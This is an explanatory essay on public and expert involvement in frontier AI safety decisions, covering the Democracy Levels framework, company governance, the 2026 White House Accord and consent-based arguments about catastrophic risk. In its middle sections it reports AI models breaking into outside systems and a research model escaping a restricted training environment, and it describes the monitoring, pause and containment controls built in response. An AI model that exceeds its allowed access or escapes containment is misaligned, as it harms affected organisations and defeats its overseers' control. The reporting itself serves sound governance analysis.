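# Public and expert involvement in decisions about AI safety

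## Which decisions are at stake, and what it means to share them

The public and experts outside the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence can take part in deciding how the technology develops. Their involvement can be as slight as reading a published test report or as strong as holding a veto. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers currently tend to settle the consequential design choices among themselves. Whether others should share in those choices depends a good deal on which choice is at stake and what "share" means.

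### Frontier AI and the field of AI safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of this kind at a given time. A developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model first learns general patterns from a very large body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model for particular uses, builds it into a product and deploys the product. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few organisations do it.

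Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on transparency in frontier AI, defines it as a model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated as models advance, a California state department must review the definition every year from 2027.

AI safety is the research and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. The scope of the field is disputed. One definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*, would include any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. The neighbouring field of AI ethics, according to *Studying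 People to Study AI* (2026), grew from older studies of how algorithms affect society and gained momentum once deployed systems did visible harm. Safety researchers concentrated at first on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. A specialist in biased hiring software and a specialist in deceptive behaviour by language models can both claim to be experts on harm from AI, but they would ask a developer different questions.

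The AI safety field began as a small research community. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and Roman Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in 2010, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). A few established academics, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took up the subject, while most of their colleagues thought it fringe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind then offered researchers more money, computing power and prestige than universities could. Much of the work now happens inside AI developers or at non-profits such as METR, which tests frontier models.

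This history makes it harder to say who counts as an "outside" expert. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how a community with roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does most good, spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving, funds much of the non-profit work and is also the main funder of Transformer. Some people in the field see this closeness as a fault. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts in 2023 and 2024 what mistakes their movement had made, and recurring answers included insularity and a past neglect of policy. The sample was too small and too hand-picked to show how common that view is.

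### Five decisions

Talk of "who decides about AI" tends to run together five decisions that can have different answers.

The first decision is whether to build more capable systems at all. Bachmann and colleagues begin their map of the development process with a similar question, which they call authorisation, about whether anyone should develop an AI system for a given purpose. They accept that the best solution may involve no technology. The question is harder to pose for frontier AI because a general-purpose system has no single use to authorise or refuse. It is harder still for superintelligence, which some developers are trying to build and which would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

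How fast to build such systems is a separate question, since someone can want them built and still want the work spread over decades. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for desirable outputs. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI made that decision about pace internally. It has also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to determining when and how development should slow or stop, which would give people outside the company a share in such decisions.

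Another decision is how much risk to accept. Tests and forecasts can suggest how likely a harm is, but they cannot determine what likelihood is acceptable. Developers make this decision in their own documents. OpenAI (2026), for example, describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system evading its developer's control. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use and to comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

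The decision most visible to outsiders is when to release a system. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Someone had to judge that the safeguards were enough given this uncertainty, and another person with the same test results might have waited. Developers also often use a model internally before customers see it, so exposure to its risks can begin before release.

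Finally, someone must decide how a system should behave, including which requests it refuses, how it handles political argument and whether it may try to change a user's mind. Some developers write a model constitution, a set of principles used to train the system. Bachmann and colleagues point out that even the choice of a training objective can build in a trade-off between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost.

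Decisions about how a model behaves are probably the easiest of the five to share, because a developer can correct a bad rule in the next version. By contrast, a developer that lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, cannot recall the copies. So a company's willingness to ask the public about behaviour is weak evidence that it would share decisions about pace, risk or release.

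### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies often say they are democratising AI, but they seldom mean that anyone else will make these decisions. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use makes AI tools available to many people, as when Stability AI promised that its image generator would let billions create art. Democratising development lets more people help build the systems, as more than a thousand volunteers did with the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits spreads the money, for instance through taxes or a proposed "windfall clause" that would bind firms to donate part of any extraordinarily large earnings. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

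Involving outsiders in decisions about safety counts as democratic governance, which can conflict with the other three kinds of democratisation. A drug-discovery tool benefits a fairly small circle of researchers, but others could repurpose it to find toxins. If the public, properly consulted, preferred to restrict such a tool, democratic governance would make its use less democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wide access is valuable only when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. The argument is persuasive about what "democratic" should mean, but it leaves open whether democratic governance would choose well.

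They also describe the aim of democratic governance as legitimacy, by which they mean acceptance that a process was fair and well considered. In a stricter sense, legitimacy is the quality that gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. People may accept a decision from a body with no right to make it, or reject one from a body that has that right, so the text below uses "legitimacy" for the stricter sense and "public acceptance" for the other.

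### Who takes part

The general public includes everyone who lives with the consequences of AI, whether or not they use it. Some people have more at stake than others. Speakers of languages that are rare in training data have a particular interest in how developers choose that data, because current systems work less well in those languages. The workers who label the data share that interest, and users who depend on one model for income or companionship have an interest in how it changes. Experts outside the companies are involved because of their knowledge. They include outside evaluators, which are organizations independent of a developer that test its systems or check its safety claims.

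Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected, including the general public. They accept that many of these people are not technical experts and will need either time to deliberate or an intermediary with enough expertise to represent them, such as a civil society organisation or a regulator. Few citizens have a view on the architecture of a neural network, but they may well have a view on whether its results should be explainable or whether it should use less energy. Experts have limits too. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but expertise in virology is not enough to decide how much of that danger a society should accept in exchange for new medicines.

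How participants are chosen also affects what they can claim to represent. Seger and colleagues note that people who volunteer for an open exercise select themselves, so the results have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They think the claim is stronger with sortition, which selects people by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly selects residents this way to learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations.

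### From being informed to deciding

The most limited way to involve outsiders in a developer's decision to release a new frontier model is to give them information. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and of the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, before or when they release a new model. The public may therefore first learn of a model's risks on the day it is released. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. They also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

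The developer could go further and consult, for example by posting its test results a month before release and inviting comments from biosecurity researchers or from anyone. Consultation means asking for views that the decision-maker is free to ignore, so the release could go ahead unchanged even if thousands of people objected.

Deliberation with influence requires more from both the participants and the developer. In deliberation, people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge. A group might question the developer's testers and their critics over several weekends, then draft conditions for release. The developer would commit beforehand to adopt the conditions or to reject them only on stated grounds. In the strongest form of involvement, outsiders decide, and the developer cannot release the model without the consent of a regulator, an assembly or some other body.

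### The Democracy Levels framework

Judging real cases requires finer distinctions than these. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers them in its Democracy Levels framework. The framework was inspired by the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. In the framework, power passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can act without anyone's approval, to a democratic process, in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

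| Level | Who holds the power | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone. | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which chooses when to hold one and what to ask. | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes. |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision that takes effect by default. The authority can amend or veto it only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. | Participants write the rules, and the company applies them unless it uses its veto. |
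| L3 | The decision binds the authority, provided that it is feasible and within the question set. | The company must apply the rules. |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when a stated condition occurs. | Every plan to deploy a new model sets off a fresh round of rule-making. |
| L5 | The democratic system also controls when and how such processes run, under checks and balances. | Participants' institutions decide when the rules need revision and by what method. |

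An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer whose release decisions are at L2 while the rules for its models' behaviour are at L4.

A company first gives up some control when it moves from L1 to L2. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system, then edited the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues rate this as arguably a move from L0 to L1. With almost no change to the participants' task, the exercise could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and as L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

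On this scale, a developer that only informs the public is at L0, however much it discloses. Consultation is L1. Deliberation reaches L2 only if its output takes effect by default. Giving a body the power to block a release requires L3 or above.

The levels measure how much power has moved, not whether it moved to a suitable body. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, although the board was not designed to represent the public. (Its broader policy opinions are advisory, and so L1.) An outside evaluator with a veto over releases would likewise have a great deal of power without being democratic. The framework therefore adds separate checks on quality: whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public knows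 about the process and accepts it. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving a poor process up the scale can commit an organisation to a badly made decision.

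## How a few companies and officials decide now

Most decisions about frontier AI in the United States are at L0 on the Democracy Levels scale. A developer's managers make them, and people outside the company usually learn about them afterwards. Federal officials can influence those managers, but mainly by asking or threatening, because Congress has given no agency the power to approve or reject a new model.

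### Why so few organisations build frontier AI

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities working alone produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing them for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. Development of frontier models is probably more concentrated than these figures suggest, since a model can be notable without being among the most capable.

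The main barrier is computing power. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a developer that stops buying chips soon falls behind. Nvidia chips account for more than 60% of that capacity, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Developers also have to commit money long before they know what a model will earn. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Commitments of that size are beyond any university, and few governments would make them.

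Skilled staff are scarce too. People learn to train frontier models largely by doing it, which is possible at only a handful of companies. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the latest year alone, according to Stanford HAI.

Much of what these people learn stays inside the companies. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used for several of the largest models or how long training took. A university researcher who doubts a company's safety claim therefore often cannot repeat the work behind it.

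Frontier AI is so expensive to build that few organisations do it. The same organisations also judge whether it is safe enough, which the expense doesn't explain. Very few companies can build a large airliner either, yet a public aviation authority must certify each design before it carries passengers.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it launched in September 2026, is a well-documented example of how a developer makes that judgement. The company's written rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

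After OpenAI's staff have tested the model, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for it. OpenAI's leadership, under chief executive Sam Altman, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who judge whether the risk is "sufficiently" low are also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

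According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with outside tools. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which also set out stronger safeguards for release. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

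Ten days later the model was already on the market. Customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The framework's highest danger rating had changed the conditions of the release but had not prevented it. The safeguards may well have justified releasing the model, but no American law required anyone outside the company to agree.

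The law governs parts of this process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's risk assessments to its duties under California's statute and the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around the company's oversight. California's statute lets developers set the thresholds, so their main legal risk under it is ignoring a published procedure.

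### Two pauses in training

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026, which shows that a company can slow down without anyone ordering it to. The pause announced in August followed a cybersecurity test in which its models got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it also held back its largest planned run while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

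OpenAI also described who could stop a run in future. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched.

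Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, arguing that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The two companies' incidents may have differed in ways that justified different responses, but each company judged its own, and nobody outside could require Anthropic to stop or tell OpenAI that it was safe to resume.

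The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but conceded that such documents could not yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

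Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

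OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's procedures in November, dividing a model's life into research, internal use and external release. OpenAI now trains models offline, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Operators can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must also pass a review before moving to the next stage.

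These rules limit the chief executive's discretion, since a veto held by several managers is harder to ignore than advice from one group. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and its leaders can rewrite the rules. The company's record gives some reason to worry about that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

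### What boards, trusts and shareholders can do

Directors oversee the managers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic choose their directors in unusual ways. OpenAI began as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The foundation owned about a quarter of the business at the time of the restructuring. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety, directors must consider the company's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

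Formally, this is a stronger check than anything in the Preparedness Framework, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to oversee. Their legal authority may also prove hard to use. The non-profit's board had the right to dismiss Altman, as it did in November 2023, but it could not run the company without the staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

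Anthropic relies on a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has a few trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors, and they can elect and remove some of the company's directors at first and eventually a majority. They don't vote on individual models, so a trustee who opposed a release could only help replace directors and hope the new ones would overrule management. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

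Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The listing brought in owners who mostly want a return, and it gave the company a daily share price, which would probably fall if a new model were delayed for long. The company also had to tell investors about the dangers, and Basu notes that the leaked prospectus contained a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI put off its listing until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

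The listing also affected who can sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. They need to hold 2% of the shares between them if the company is private, but shares worth $2 million are enough if it is listed. Many more shareholders can therefore sue now, but a person who owns no shares still cannot, even if an Anthropic model might harm them.

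### What federal officials can do

Officials can examine models before release if the companies let them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to such reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June President Donald Trump signed an order asking AI companies for early access to their models. The order allows 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials may learn of a danger before the public does, but a company that released the model anyway would not break the order.

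By September the dispute had shifted to how fast AI should be developed. Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, one of several calls that month to slow down. Trump responded to these calls by threatening the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development (Austin, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 2026). A company that pauses alone mostly risks its market position, but companies that pause together may also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Developers had been calling that law the biggest obstacle to cooperation on safety.

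Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission, which could bring such a case, had opened an investigation into AI's possible harms to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made the investigation public on 30 September, the morning after he attended a White House ceremony with the heads of several companies under investigation. Days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force", which manages the government's relations with those same companies. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", not only systems far beyond human ability.) Austin suspects that the administration is holding antitrust enforcement in reserve to use against any coordination it dislikes. The suspicion has some basis in an FTC official's statement that "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." But the motive is hard to prove, and the FTC may simply be investigating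 harm to consumers.

### The White House Accord

At the ceremony on 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build frontier models. Nvidia, the sixth, supplies most of the chips. The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, set out in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

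1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

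Only the third layer involves people outside the company, and they cannot stop anything, because they report their findings to the company's own directors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. That may help with the antitrust problem, although a president's approval is not a legal exemption.

Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility of later turning the measures into law. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were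 already taking responsibility. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Wheeler's objection is hard to answer from the accord's current text. The accord sets no agreed level of risk, so a company can satisfy all four layers with controls that work as designed but are too weak. It does commit companies to outside audits and board review, which some might otherwise have skipped. That could matter a good deal if Congress later made the same layers compulsory.

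### A self-regulator without a regulator above it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up and fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Austin reports that it would coordinate testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents. The companies have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

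FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, shows that an industry can police itself with some force. It examines firms, fines them and can expel people from the business. But it operates under federal law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join, so they can't escape a penalty by resigning. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, so it could step in if FINRA became too lenient or treated a small firm unfairly.

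The planned authority for AI has no public agency above it. Suppose its tests found that a member's new model could help an amateur attack a power grid. The authority could advise against release, and the other members could pressure the developer. If the developer released the model anyway, no public body would be responsible for enforcing the finding, and the developer could leave the authority. Outsiders would also have no one to appeal to if the members agreed on weak standards. Austin doubts that Congress will soon create a public overseer. Bills to create a federal AI regulator exist, but none has become law.

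Even so, the authority could be useful, because three developers will probably learn faster if they compare test methods and report incidents to one another. The comparison with FINRA fails on enforcement, which is the part that would matter most when a company's commercial interest conflicted with a safety finding.

### What the companies say about who should decide

The companies' public statements often favour sharing power. OpenAI's published principles call for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes, as Daly (2026) notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* more specifically proposes common rules on transparency, public institutions that can test models before deployment, and a joint effort by developers and governments to control the pace of AI development. Here "democratic" mainly means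 that elected governments write rules that developers help to design, and the proposals don't give citizens a direct part in deciding.

At the end of November 2026, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company made a more specific proposal. They called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, to be moved as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, and the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Those details would determine who held power. If developers judged their own evidence, the arrangement would resemble the accord, but if a public body had the right to reject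 that evidence, it could veto all frontier development.

In an October interview that Austin quotes, Altman also said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency, and contrasted this with Anthropic's stricter approach. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that decision. Looser restrictions leave more choices to users, which is what Seger and colleagues call democratic use, but they give no voice to people who bear the risk without using the product.

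Another dispute was about whether humans should keep making the decisions at all. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei also said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society.

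The executives agreed in public that humans should stay in control, but that principle does not specify which humans. Control by a chief executive who can overrule every machine and outsider would satisfy it as well as control by a parliament.

### The companies' case for keeping the decisions

Developers and their supporters have reasons beyond self-interest for the present arrangement, including the companies' knowledge and speed. A company's staff see a model's behaviour before anyone else does, and a system that is breaking into outside computers has to be stopped before a committee could hold a hearing. A legislature could not meet OpenAI's half-hour limit for resolving an alarm. This is a good argument for leaving emergency stops to company staff, but a much weaker one for letting them set thresholds or approve releases, which take weeks or months anyway.

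Company leaders also argue that they don't need a regulator to make them care about safety, because customers will abandon products they can't trust. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House. The pauses support this to some extent. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research from the new security measures, and nobody had forced it to accept them. But it paused only after its models had escaped, and customers can punish a company only for failures they hear about. They also have no particular reason to punish it for a danger that falls mostly on other people.

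Competition also matters, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to less careful rivals, some of them abroad. China produced 30 of 2025's notable models, and no American rule would bind Alibaba. Anthropic has long given a related reason for building frontier AI, saying that if someone is going to develop it, developers who take the dangers seriously should be among the leaders. OpenAI draws a different lesson from the same pressure in its November proposal. If restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage only when rivals don't share it, common rules would let every developer be more careful. Competition is therefore a poor reason to let each company decide for itself, even if it may be a reason not to regulate one company or one country alone.

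In September, some executives wanted to discuss slowing down, and the president threatened to punish them for it. This is a further argument for corporate control, whose critics often assume that public officials would be more cautious than executives. An agency with the legal power to halt a training run might, under such a president, use that power to keep one going.

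## Do people exposed to the risk have a right to a say?

AI companies defend making these decisions themselves mostly by arguing that it leads to better results, since they know their models best and can act fastest. Some philosophers and legal scholars think that even a developer that judged every release correctly could wrong people by deciding for them, because anyone whose life is at stake has a claim to share in the decision.

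### A danger that nobody accepted

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman faced a similar choice over the release of GPT-5, but Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the eight billion people whom a sufficiently dangerous model might kill. The passengers also knew the risk, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of it for a new model.

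A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but the larger benefit doesn't remove the developer's reason to ask the people at risk. A passenger on the way to an emergency operation might well agree to the jump, but would still want the driver to ask first.

The argument has four steps:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death is wrong unless they have accepted it or there is some other adequate justification.
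2. By building frontier AI, developers expose almost everyone to such a risk.
3. Almost nobody has accepted it, and the developers have no other adequate justification.
4. So developers wrong almost everyone when they build frontier AI on their own authority.

People inside the industry disagree widely about how large the risk is. Some probabilities are too small to matter, and Häggström would not object to a one in 10^30 chance of everyone dying. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000. He takes that seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He puts the actual risk well into double-digit percentages and argues that developers should have to show it is small before they release a model.

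The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each model separately. Accepting the risk of one model does not mean accepting the combined risk of a series. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

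### Why driving is allowed

Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. If everyone at risk could refuse, nobody could drive, fly aircraft over houses or run a chemical plant. Ordinary risks must therefore have some justification other than individual consent.

One careful driver adds very little danger, and a century of accident records shows how little. Most people who bear the risk of driving also benefit from cars. Injured people can claim compensation, and voters can elect lawmakers who will lower the speed limit.

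People object much more when those conditions are missing. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the man's wife said. The residents presumably put up with ordinary traffic every day, but Google was using their streets for an experiment whose risks nobody had yet measured.

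Frontier AI resembles the experiment more than the traffic. More than a billion people use AI and benefit from it, but a few companies create the danger, and a person who never uses a chatbot would suffer as much as anyone if developers lost control of a system. Compensation is also a weak safeguard. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a proposal from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. Tsalidis wants strict liability, under which a developer would pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove negligence. That would make developers more careful about many disasters. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of damages is the weakest deterrent against the worst harms.

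### What consent could mean for billions of people

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. Häggström considers extending this to large engineering projects and finds that it doesn't work. If each of eight billion people had a veto, any one of them could stop a project that affects everybody, even if almost everyone else wanted it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out.

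Accepting the terms of service of a writing aid is hardly agreement to a risk of catastrophe, though developers might count it as consent. Hundreds of millions of people have accepted a chatbot's terms, but non-users have not agreed even to those. Developers might also argue that people would consent if they understood what AI could do for them. That would be a guess made by the party that wants to take the risk, like a taxi driver's guess that a sleeping passenger would agree to one.

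Häggström's alternative is collective consent. He asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met anywhere. Émile Torres seems to have something similar in mind. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the consent of "the people", a phrase that suggests a public acting together.

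Collective consent does not mean that everyone consents. Voters on the losing side of a referendum about superintelligence would face a danger they had voted against, much as taxpayers must pay for policies they oppose. If the result binds them, it is because the majority had the authority to decide for them. The complaint that people did not consent to a risk therefore becomes a complaint that a developer has less authority than an electorate to accept it on their behalf.

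### Who counts as affected

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, report that political theorists broadly regard an arrangement as democratic to the extent that the people affected by its decisions have an equal say in them, directly or indirectly. On this account, because AI affects nearly everyone, nearly everyone should share in setting its goals for its governance to be democratic.

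This argument applies even when AI poses no danger, as with a perfectly safe system that replaced most teachers. It also covers who decides which options are considered. Erman and Furendal object that debates about AI usually ignore this and judge proposals by their outcomes. A public panel that could choose between two sets of safeguards for a new model, but could not object to the model itself, would have little influence on the most important decision.

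Taken literally, the principle is too broad. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal deeply affects the suitor, and a new bakery affects the old one across the street, but neither the suitor nor the old baker is entitled to a vote. The principle is more plausible if limited to effects on basic interests, such as survival or the ability to earn a living. That version strongly supports a public say in how much catastrophic risk to accept, and gives weaker support to a vote on how a chatbot tells jokes. Companies have mostly invited the public to comment on how models behave while keeping decisions about pace and risk for themselves.

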